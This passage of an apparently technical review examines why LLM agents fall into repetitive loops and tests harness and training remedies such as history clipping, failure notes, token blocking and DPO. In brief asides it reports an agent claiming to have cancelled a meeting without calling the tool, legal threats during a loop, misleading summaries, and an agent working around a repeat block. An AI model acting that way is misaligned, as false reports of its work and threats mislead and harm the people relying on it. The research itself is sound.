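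### Lost memory in a loop's clothing

The most informative result in *DeLoop* is that deleting the record of an agent's most recent completed call made the agent much more likely to repeat it. At each of 300 points in Qwen3-8B's summarised runs, Chen and colleagues sampled the next action eight times with the call and its result in the history and eight times without them. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

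The agent was much less likely to repeat an action when it had a record of having taken it, which is the opposite of history-driven collapse. The same was true at 150 points where the agent had actually looped, where it repeated the call in 16.5% of samples with the record and 53.3% without it. Most of the extra loops under summarisation therefore seem to happen because the agent loses the record of what it has done.

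This seems to contradict Gumaan's finding that a record of a failed call makes the call more likely. The results may differ because of how much the model favoured the call beforehand. At the 150 looping points, Qwen3-8B chose the call in 73.7% of samples when the history ended before the call's first use. In Gumaan's game experiments, too, a record of a move made it less likely if the model already favoured it, and it was mainly unlikely moves that became more likely.

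Chen and colleagues varied the record further to see which part mattered. A note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it left the rate at 73.9%. Adding the result that the call would return lowered it to 29.0%. The model was evidently responding to the result rather than to the mention of the action.

Lost memory can't explain every loop, though. Qwen3-8B still looped in 29% of runs when it had its full history. With summaries, it repeated a call that was still verbatim in the context in 25.2% of runs. Having a record of a call also became less effective at preventing repetition over time. The agent repeated a call in 4.9% of samples taken immediately after it, and in 16.5% of samples taken at the later point where it had looped.

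With the full history, the share of steps that were loops rose from 2.3% in the first five steps to 13.9% in steps 15 to 19. The growing amount of self-written text could cause this rise, but later steps also have more earlier calls to repeat, and the easier tasks have often finished by then, which leaves the harder ones.

Deleting one record leaves the rest of the agent's text in place, so this experiment doesn't show whether the history as a whole encourages repetition. A better comparison would replace the transcript with an accurate list of completed calls and their results, in words the agent didn't write. If the agent then looped less, its own text would be the cause, but if it looped just as often, the cause would more likely be weak planning or a failure to use the information it had.

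## Changing what the agent sees or is allowed to write

A record of past steps sometimes makes an agent more likely to repeat itself and sometimes prevents repetition. The harness controls which records the model reads and which of the model's outputs to accept, so a developer can change both without retraining the model.

### Deleting old turns

The simplest change is a sliding window, which keeps only the last few turns. Sinha and colleagues tried this on their running-sum task with Gemma 3 12B, and smaller windows let the model go longer without a mistake. But the task suits a window unusually well, because the model needs only the last total, the new word and the dictionary to work out the next total. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed window works only when a task has no long-range dependencies.

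A window also works poorly when an agent is stuck, because it keeps the latest turns, which are the repetitive ones. Wan and colleagues instead propose clipping, which lets the history grow until it would reach twelve turns and then cuts it back to the latest one. The model therefore sees six turns on average, as it would with a six-turn window, but the number varies from one to eleven. Right after a cut, the model can no longer see a pattern such as left, right, left, right, which is probably why clipping rescued many of the maze runs that had a bad opening, while a six-turn window didn't.

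The table gives average scores out of 100 over eight environments: the maze, household chores, online shopping, a crafting game and four puzzles. All the models sampled at temperature 0.8.

| What the model sees | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| Last six turns | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Clipped history | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
| Clipped history plus summaries | 68.8 | 57.9 | 67.5 |

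Qwen3-8B scored 4 points higher with clipping than with a window, a difference much larger than the reported standard errors of about 0.6 points each. Llama's gain of 0.6 points may be due to chance.

Clipping occasionally shows the model more than six turns, but this extra memory alone doesn't explain its advantage, since Qwen3-8B scored only 60.7 with a constant window of eleven turns. Too little memory also hurts, as the model scored 62.2 when it could never see more than one turn. Regular cuts seem to matter, and they have to be deep, because the score fell to 62.1 when the harness kept six turns at each cut instead of one.

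These comparisons delete whole turns, including the results the agent received. They show that less history can help, but not whether the agent's own words or the amount of text caused the harm. Deleting only the agent's replies while keeping the results would separate the two causes.

Wan and colleagues also tested a method that puts the two old turns most similar to the present situation back into the context. With the same average amount of text, Qwen3-8B averaged 67.1 with clipping alone and 61.1 or 62.5 with this method, depending on how the harness handled recent turns. The gap was widest in the maze. When an agent is going back and forth, the most similar past turns may well be earlier rounds of the same loop.

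Clipping is also faster than a window because it changes the beginning of the context only at each cut, rather than at every step. Between cuts the beginning stays the same, so the harness can reuse the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. Wan and colleagues measured a two- to sevenfold speed-up in reading the context.

### Summaries and their errors

Replacing deleted turns with a summary, to preserve their useful information, did no better on average than plain clipping in Wan's eight environments. A harder test used BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. An agent that saw only summaries after each cut answered 27.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 25.0% for an agent that saw nothing of the deleted turns, a difference within the margin of error.

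The summaries did make the agent answer before its step limit more often, on 64% of questions, up from 29% without summaries. But only 37% of these early answers were right, down from 56%. Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summaries misled the agent. The drop in accuracy isn't quite enough to establish this, because early correct answers rose from 16% to 24% of all questions. The agent may simply have answered harder questions early instead of searching until the limit.

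Reading the summaries gives better evidence. In 15 failed runs, Wan and colleagues found 10 summaries that presented something uncertain as fact. One named a television series as the match for a question, then listed a key criterion as unconfirmed. Seven summaries left out failed searches, which can lead an agent to repeat them. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often successful runs had equally bad summaries.

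The agent gave early, less accurate answers less often when it could also see its last six turns. But in that setup summaries brought no benefit. The agent answered 28.1% of questions correctly with summaries and 29.3% with clipping alone.

### Replacing a failed call with a note

Deleting turns removes everything in them. Gumaan tested a narrower change, which removes the text of a failed call but keeps the diagnosis. For the room booking that failed because "Friday" wasn't a date, the history would contain something like this:

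`[attempt 1 failed: book_room, an argument was badly formatted; that call is not repeatable]`

The tool software writes the note from its own error type, so the method needs no extra call to the model. In the six small models, the usual record of a failed tool call raised the log-probability of repeating that call by an average of 17.4 nats. With the note, the rise was 4.1 nats, or 76% smaller. Greedy decoding no longer repeated the failed call in five of the models, and repeated it in 2% of cases in the sixth. On program repair, the note made the failed program less likely than it had been before the attempt.

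The wording of the note contributes little to this. In two models, the bare message "attempt 1 failed" reduced the probability of a repeat slightly more than the full note did, although it contains no information about how to correct the call. Moving the failed call further back in the history, instead of removing it, undid only about 5% of the effect.

Gumaan also compared six harnesses on the 24 office tasks in which Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own calls. Each run used greedy decoding and had at most six steps. The table gives the results in per cent. A run counts as ending in a loop if the agent repeated an action and ran out of steps.

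| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed call and error kept | 42 | 31 | 29 |
| The same, plus "do not repeat" | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| Note in place of the call | 33 | 16 | 8 |
| Failed step deleted | 33 | 80 | 67 |
| Failed call kept, repeat blocked | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| Note, and repeat blocked | 33 | 7 | 4 |

The note roughly halved the repeats, though with so few tasks this could be chance. It didn't help the agent solve more tasks, partly because 18% of this model's actions weren't tool calls. For instance, the model would write that it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool that cancels meetings.

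### Cleaning a draft before reusing it

A failed solution to a hard problem may contain sound steps, which would be lost if a note replaced the whole solution. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning a wrong draft before the model writes a new solution. In "revise", the model improves the draft. In "filter", it plans a strategy without the draft, then uses the plan to select the draft's correct and useful steps.

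The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, on a mathematics contest (HMMT 2025), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and a test of reasoning about code (CRUXEval). The prompts used for these scores did not include an instruction to check the draft while writing the final solution.

| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
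| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA-Diamond | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, CRUXEval | 75.8 | 54.0 | 65.4 | 62.9 |
| Nemotron-32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |

Filtering beat the uncleaned draft in all 18 combinations of model and task. Revising was less reliable, perhaps because the model has to work through the whole wrong argument and is influenced by it again. Part of filtering's advantage may come from the plan, which in effect lets the model start the problem again.

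Both methods at least double the computation. A single attempt without a draft needs less, and it scored higher than filtering in 13 of the 18 combinations. If a draft is known to be wrong, the harness should usually discard it. Cleaning makes more sense when it's unclear whether the draft is right, because correct drafts help a great deal. But Cheng and colleagues tested cleaning only on wrong drafts, so we don't know how much good material it would remove from correct ones.

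### Blocking a failed call

A harness can also leave the history alone and prevent the model from writing the same call again. Gumaan did this by changing token probabilities while the model writes:

1. When a call fails, the harness stores its sequence of tokens.
2. As the model writes its next action, the harness compares the latest tokens with the beginning of each stored call.
3. If the model has written all of a stored call except its last token, the harness sets the probability of that last token to zero.
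4. The model continues with the most probable token that remains.

The harness blocks the last token because a corrected call often begins the same way as the failed one. `book_room(room="B12", day="2026-10-09")` shares most of its text with the failed booking, so blocking the first token would rule out both.

This design is also easy to get around. The harness blocks the closing bracket only after the model has written `book_room(room="B12", day="Friday"`. If a comma is the next most probable token, the model adds another argument to the same bad call.

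The agent behaved very similarly in the unit-conversion task, where it had written the same faulty line five times. With the block, it wrote the line once, then kept writing it with fragments of the error message added as an extra argument. When the harness used both the block and the note, the agent added text-replacement commands instead, and none of the altered calls could work in either case.

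The fall in exact repeats from 31% to 8% therefore overstates how often the agent changed its approach. Gumaan also counted repeats with the arguments in any order, and the rate was still 8%, but a call with an added argument still counted as new. The agent solved the same number of tasks with and without the block.

A permanent block can also forbid the right action, such as stocking the vending machine once the goods have arrived or trying again after a dropped connection. The block would need to expire when the situation changes, so the harness would have to detect the change. Gumaan adds that an agent that keeps trying new things may do more damage than one that is stuck, if its actions have lasting effects.

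### Telling the model not to repeat itself

An instruction is the easiest remedy to try. Gumaan added "Do not repeat a call that has already failed" to the system prompt and asked the model to change the call before trying again. In the two models tested, the log-probability of a repeat rose by 0.07 nats, which isn't clearly different from zero. In the 24 office tasks, repeats fell from 31% to 24% of failed actions, which could also be due to chance.

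Gumaan links this to earlier research where telling a model to avoid something made it more likely to mention it. That explanation doesn't fit well here, because the instruction doesn't name the call. The call was already in the history, and the instruction may just have been too weak to counteract it.

Yet the instruction raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, the only clear improvement in the comparison. The agent also wrote less, averaging 47 tokens per run instead of 67. Gumaan offers no firm explanation, and 24 tasks with one small model aren't enough to find one. A developer who cares more about solving tasks than avoiding loops might include the instruction, since it takes almost no effort to add.

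Asking a model to check its own work had mixed results in the running-sum task. Sinha and colleagues told the models to verify their previous total on every turn and redo the whole sum if necessary. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step became more accurate at first. But the checks made every turn longer, so the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then fell more steeply. Qwen3 with thinking on hardly improved, and it sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

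### Should a retry start from a clean context?

Yang recommends clearing a failed attempt from the context before a retry. In Gumaan's office tasks, the harness closest to this advice deleted each failed step, and it did worst. Exact repeats rose from 31% to 80% of failed actions, and 16 of the 24 runs ended in a loop.

The 80% figure is close to the maximum the test allows. If an agent's first step succeeds and the next five are the same failing call, four of the five failures count as repeats. The agent evidently almost never switched to a different call after one had failed. Deleting the failure restored the context that had produced it, so greedy decoding chose the same action again.

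Yang's argument depends on clean attempts being independent. With greedy decoding and a fully restored environment, the attempts are nearly identical, so three solve hardly more tasks than one. Gumaan's result shows that the assumption of independence can fail, but it doesn't show that leaving a failed attempt in the context is harmless.

Sampling allows retries from a clean context to differ. If the failing action has a probability of 0.6 in that context, three sampled retries will all repeat it 22% of the time, compared with 97% at a probability of 0.99. A clean restart therefore helps only if the model has reasonable alternatives, and post-training often leaves few.

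The two methods also delete different amounts. Gumaan removed one failed step and kept the successful steps before it, so the agent had only one place to choose differently. Yang considers restarting the agent's whole task, which lets it choose differently at every step. If an agent follows its earlier path with probability 0.95 at each of eight steps, it will depart from that path in about a third of its restarts.

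Removing earlier steps from the context can help or hurt. The small models İşcan tested did better when they started afresh than when they were shown their failed program and told only to fix it. But in Chen's experiment, deleting the record of a completed call made Qwen3-8B much more likely to repeat the call, even with sampling, because the record contained a result the model needed.

A short note about the failure is a reasonable compromise. It changes the context, so even greedy decoding can give a different action, and it doesn't supply the failed text for the model to copy. In the office tasks, the repeat rate was 16% with the note and 80% after a plain deletion, though the note made no difference in the unit-conversion task. A harness that uses greedy decoding should therefore not rely on a clean context alone. If it samples, a full restart is worth trying, especially after a long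 attempt built on a wrong idea.

### Detecting a loop and stopping it

Many agent frameworks have a loop detector or a limit on the number of steps. A basic detector could stop a run when the agent makes the same call with the same arguments and gets the same result three times in a row. This needs no access to the model and limits the waste to a few calls.

Such a rule would miss most of the loops described so far. The coding agent with the failing test worded its bad edit differently each time. An agent that alternates between two rooms never makes the same move twice in a row. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept changing its legal threats, and o3-mini made no tool calls that a detector could count.

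A looser rule, which compares the meaning of actions or looks for longer cycles, would catch more of these but also stop useful work. An agent that makes the same small correction in forty files produces forty very similar actions. Even a rule that counts only calls with unchanged results would stop an agent that keeps getting "still running" when it checks on a long calculation.

Stopping the run also doesn't complete the task. The harness could instead clip the history or insert a note only when the detector finds repetition. One of Wan's examples suggests that this might work. An agent doing household chores got an unexpected result, apparently decided that the task was impossible, and wrote "exit" over and over until the next scheduled cut removed its history. A detector would have flagged the loop after a few repetitions.

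Some endless loops come from the harness. Gumaan cites *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), in which Xinyi Hou and colleagues searched the source code of 6,549 projects for feedback paths with no limit. That search can find programs that would let an agent run forever, but it can't show whether the model will repeat itself.

### Less detailed observations

Giving an agent less information about its surroundings can apparently make it less repetitive. In *Probing Embodied LLMs* (2026), Oussama Zenkri and Oliver Brock had a model solve a mechanical puzzle. According to Gumaan's summary of their work, degrading the agent's observations raised its success rate by a factor of up to 2.85, which Zenkri and Brock attributed to fewer repetitive loops.

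This fits the idea that an agent needs something to change before it will act differently. If the degraded observations varied between steps, the model would never have received the same context twice, so its input would have varied much as sampling varies its choices. The degraded observations may also have given it less text to imitate. Even so, degrading observations isn't a good general remedy, because most tasks require information about what the agent's actions did.

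### What the agent loses

Nearly all of these methods can take away something useful. GPT-4o-mini did best with its full history in two of Wan's eight environments.

| GPT-4o-mini | Full history | Last six turns | Clipped | Clipped plus summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 62.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
| Online shopping | 45.5 | 37.8 | 39.8 | 42.2 |
| Crafting game | 52.0 | 55.0 | 81.8 | 66.7 |

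In the crafting game, the same model gained almost 30 points from clipping. The effect of clipping depends on the model as well as the task. On household chores, that model did better with its full history, but Qwen3-8B did better with clipping (67.7 against 61.0).

Wan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B 16 times on each of 50 household tasks, both with clipping and with a six-turn window. Success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points on ten tasks, and clipping did better on nine of them. Some differences of this size would arise by chance with 16 runs, and the two methods scored about the same over the full set of household tasks. Still, the extra turns helped in some cases, such as a task where the agent had to inspect several objects in sequence and, with too short a history, could no longer tell which ones it had already checked.

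Rewriting a failed call as a note carries the same risk on a smaller scale. A note that identifies the problem may be enough if the call used the wrong argument name. But if one digit in a long value was wrong, the agent may need to see the original value to find the mistake, and that value is no longer in its context. Gumaan expects the method to work worst in such cases but didn't test them separately.

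It isn't always possible to predict which details an agent will need later. An agent searching a house may open a drawer and see a key on its second turn, but not need the key until it reaches a locked cabinet on its fifteenth. If the harness never shows more than eleven turns, it has removed the record of the key by then, and the agent has to search the house again.

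## Training models to resist their own history

A harness can remove or block repetitive text, but the model still tends to continue whatever remains in its context. Training could weaken that tendency. This requires examples of good behaviour in a repetitive context, which are scarce because an agent stuck in a loop seldom produces any.

### Preferring the action from a short history

Wan and colleagues build training pairs by having the model act twice from the same position, once after reading its full history and once after reading only the recent turns. If the two actions differ, they keep the pair and label the short-history action as better. They don't check which action works, but base the label on average performance. Both models they trained scored about ten points higher with the last six turns than with the full history.

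The agent then took the long-history action, so the run continued as a repetitive agent's would, and the next pair came from a situation where the model needed training. The two histories had to differ by at least 20 steps. Each of the eight environments supplied 1,000 pairs.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let c be the short history, aₛ the short-history action and aₗ the long-history action. If π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed copy from before training, the loss for one pair is

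−log σ(β · [log(π(aₛ | c) / π₀(aₛ | c)) − log(π(aₗ | c) / π₀(aₗ | c))]),

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each inner logarithm measures how much training has changed the probability of one action. The loss falls when the short-history action gains on the other one.

Suppose an agent in a maze has been going right and left. Given the long history, it chooses "right" again, but given the short one, it chooses "up". Before training, the model assigns "up" a probability of 0.2 and "right" 0.4 when given the short history. Its copy assigns the same probabilities, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training changes both probabilities to 0.3, the ratios of new to old probability are 1.5 for "up" and 0.75 for "right", and the difference between their logarithms is 0.693. With β = 1, the loss would fall to 0.405. Wan and colleagues used β = 0.01, at which it falls only to 0.690, so a much larger difference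 would still reduce the loss substantially.

The loss scores both actions given the short history, even though the model generated the repetitive one from the long history. Training therefore discourages the repetitive action without using the long history as input.

The table gives average scores over the eight environments, before and after training.

| What the model sees | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
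|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Last six turns | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Clipped history | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| Clipped history plus summaries | 68.8 | 70.8 | 57.9 | 58.3 |

With clipping, training raised Qwen's score by 3.6 points, about five times the standard error of the difference. Two thirds of that gain came from the maze and online shopping. Llama barely changed. Half of the 1.2-point gain reported for Llama comes from clipping, because that figure compares the trained model with clipping to the untrained model with a six-turn window.

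It isn't clear why Llama gained so little from training, since a long history harmed it as much as it did Qwen. Llama repeated its last action less often, so there may have been less repetition for training to remove. Even for Qwen, shortening the history worked better than training. The trained model with its full history scored six points lower than the untrained model with a six-turn window.

The training pairs came from the same environments as the tests, so Qwen may partly have learned those tasks. To limit memorisation, Wan and colleagues repeated the training but adjusted only 0.02% of the model's parameters, and the average was still 71.0. This makes it less likely that the model memorised particular situations, but it doesn't show that the benefit extends to new kinds of task.

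### Rewarding correct answers despite planted mistakes

When a program can check the answers, researchers don't have to assume that a shorter history produces better ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the program gives each of the model's answers a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes answers with higher-than-expected rewards more likely.

In ordinary training, the model draws its answer y from π(y | x), so it gets no practice in ignoring a wrong answer already in the prompt. Nam and colleagues add a wrong answer c to the prompt, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's earlier reply. The model then draws y from π(y | x, c), and copying c earns no reward.

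The researchers trained three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on either ARC, a set of school science questions, or ToMBench, a test of reasoning about what other people think. They then tested the models on both of these and four other question sets. When the context contained a wrong answer from the assistant, the models were 43% more accurate than after ordinary reinforcement learning, and when the wrong answer came from the user, they were 60% more accurate. Both figures are relative gains averaged over models and tasks. With a DPO version of the method, the gains were 34% and 35%, respectively.

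The results behind these averages vary widely. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the same assistant mistake appears three times in the context, along with the untrained model's score in a clean context for comparison.

| Model and test | Untrained, clean context | Untrained | Ordinary training | Training with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC | 85.7 | 55.4 | 70.9 | 88.3 |
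| Gemma 2 2B, GPQA-Diamond | 13.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 45.1 | 16.9 | 15.6 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 40.9 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MotiveBench (people's motives) | 67.4 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 62.1 |

Gemma recovered fully on ARC, and Qwen3-4B recovered most of its loss on MotiveBench, which it had not seen in training. On the unseen academic tests in the table, the two Qwen models stayed far below their clean scores.

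The 60% figure also depends heavily on one baseline score. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-3B scored 72% on ARC before training and 14% after ordinary reinforcement learning. If that score had stayed at 72%, the overall gain would have been about 46%.

Gemma may have learned to treat answers in its context as wrong, rather than to ignore them. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 33.8% with the wrong answer in view, far more than it had scored without one. A model that ruled out that answer and guessed among the other three options would score 33%. Answers in the context were wrong in these tests, but often aren't in ordinary use. However, Gemma's score without a wrong answer in view was below the 25% expected from guessing, so problems with the format of its answers may also have affected the result.

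### Why ignoring a mistake doesn't produce a new answer

Nam and colleagues also repeated their test of three successive attempts on the trained models. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B reached 54% by the third attempt, the same as before any training. Qwen2.5-3B reached 42%, compared with 41% after ordinary training. Gemma improved more, from 27% to 35%. The researchers conclude that resisting planted mistakes doesn't necessarily make a model better at correcting itself.

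Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 questions from a clean context and never solves the other 40. If every prompt contains a planted mistake, the model will fail some of the 60 by copying the mistake, and training it to ignore the mistake can correct those failures. If the model instead answers each question and then tries again, the only wrong answers in its context are for the 40 questions it can't solve, so ignoring them doesn't help.

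Nam and colleagues used greedy decoding for the repeated attempts, so a model that completely ignored its first answer would write the same answer again. To find a new one, the model has to treat the failed answer as evidence of what not to try, and it needs another approach that works.

### Starting afresh after a wrong draft

Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to check a draft solution and then either reuse it or start again. They chose this model because contextual drag greatly lowered its scores. They trained it on 80,000 examples from mathematics problems with known answers, half with a wrong draft and half with a correct one.

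For each wrong draft, they took reasoning in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong and joined it to reasoning in which the model had solved the same problem from a clean context. Between the two, they inserted a short statement that the problem needs a new solution. For each correct draft, they followed the model's check with a fixed text that reuses the draft's answer.

The training itself was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For a problem x, a draft d and an assembled text y, it minimises

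−Σ log π(yᵢ | x, d, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

which makes each token of the text more likely after the tokens before it. The clean solution never mentions the draft, so the model practises solving the problem as if the draft weren't there, although it is still in the context.

The table gives the model's scores on four sets of contest problems, in per cent.

| Contest | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after | Right draft, before | Right draft, after |
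|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

On AIME 2024, training recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to a wrong draft, but that set has only ten problems. On the other three contests, it recovered 6%, 22% and 18%. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarding only correct final answers, did no better on any contest, with gains of 2 to 5 points.

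The model can start over only if it detects that the draft is wrong. In attempts where the trained model did detect this, it solved 39% of the AIME 2025 problems and 45% of the HMMT 2025 problems, well above its overall scores. Some of that difference is a selection effect, because errors are probably easier to detect in drafts for easier problems.

### What happens to correct history

With a correct draft, the trained model scored 22 to 28 points lower than before training. It did about as well as the original model did without a draft, except on HMMT 2025, where it did clearly worse. Reusing every correct draft would have scored 100%, so the model was evidently rejecting many of them or making mistakes while checking them. Half of its training examples showed it reusing a correct draft, so a balanced data set wasn't enough to prevent this.

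The training improves overall accuracy only if enough drafts are wrong. On AIME 2024, the model gained 23.1 points with wrong drafts and lost 22.5 with right ones, so the training helps overall if at least half the drafts are wrong. The threshold is 93% on AIME 2025 and 81% on each HMMT set. GPT-OSS-20B's own first attempts at these problems are wrong 41% to 60% of the time, so if it were refining its own drafts, the training would probably make little difference on AIME 2024 and lower its accuracy on the other three sets.

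The long-versus-short pairs carry a similar risk. When an agent needs something it saw long ago, it may choose the right action only if it has the full history, and training would then favour the wrong action. Wan and colleagues got better results when they preferred actions based on six turns to those based on the full history (72.5) than when they preferred actions based on one turn to those based on six (70.3), so the shortest history was not the best source of preferred actions.

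They also checked whether training had damaged Qwen's general abilities. Its scores on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux changed by less than 0.3 points. But those tests consist of separate questions, so they don't measure whether the model has become worse at using a history.

A tool result is often the most valuable part of an agent's history. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B rarely repeated a completed tool call while the call and its result were in the context. A model that had learned to discount everything in its history might repeat completed calls more often, so a test of such training should include tasks where the agent needs an earlier result.

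### When reinforcement learning narrows an agent

Training can unintentionally teach an agent to disregard its context. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, the model completes whole runs, and training makes the actions in the more successful runs more likely. Because the model produces its own training data, a habit that leads to success early in training becomes more common in later runs.

*RAGEN* (2025) reports that agents trained this way on Sokoban and on a bandit task, a repeated choice between uncertain rewards, improved at first but eventually collapsed. They fell into what the paper calls an "echo trap", reusing memorised lines of reasoning while variety and performance declined. On WebShop, the online shopping task, training succeeded with both algorithms tested.

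The algorithms, PPO and GRPO, also differed in stability. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. PPO took longer to collapse than GRPO on Sokoban and the bandit task, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, a navigation game on slippery ice.

The echo trap is not history-driven collapse, because it changes the weights. A new session won't remove it.

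Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a form of narrowing that entropy can miss. They call it template collapse, meaning that the model's reasoning still varies but no longer depends on the situation. If X is the context and Z is the reasoning, the total variety splits in the same way as the entropy of pooled runs:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning Z depends on the context X, and H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies when the context stays the same. An agent that picks its plan at random, whatever the puzzle, has high H(Z | X) but zero mutual information. Someone who measured only H(Z | X) would find this agent more diverse than one that always picks the right plan.

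Wang and colleagues estimate this dependence by taking the reasoning from a batch of contexts and calculating how probable each piece would be in every context in the batch. If the reasoning depends on its context, it should usually be most probable in the one it came from. If it ignored context entirely, then in a batch of 64 it would be most probable in its own context only 1.6% of the time. In their training runs, this measure fell before performance did, while entropy stayed high.

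Their explanation begins with tasks on which every attempt gets the same reward. If four attempts get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, training can reinforce the first two, but if all four get 0, it has no basis for favouring any of them. Training usually also includes terms that keep the model close to its starting point or keep its output varied, and these still change the weights in the same way whatever the task. When most tasks provide no useful comparison, these terms dominate and the model's reasoning loses its connection to the context.

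The proposed remedy is to train only on the tasks whose rewards vary most between attempts. For Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, this raised the best score reached during training from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. The average over the tested tasks rose in every configuration, but by only 0.8 points with one variant of GRPO. All the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer.

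Wang and colleagues also trained separate models on tasks with different amounts of reward variation. Performance and estimated mutual information were highest where rewards varied most. This supports their explanation, but models learn more from tasks with varied rewards anyway, so performance should improve even if template collapse played no part. The filter also can't distinguish skill from luck, and on Frozen Lake its advantage disappeared once at least 80% of moves were random.
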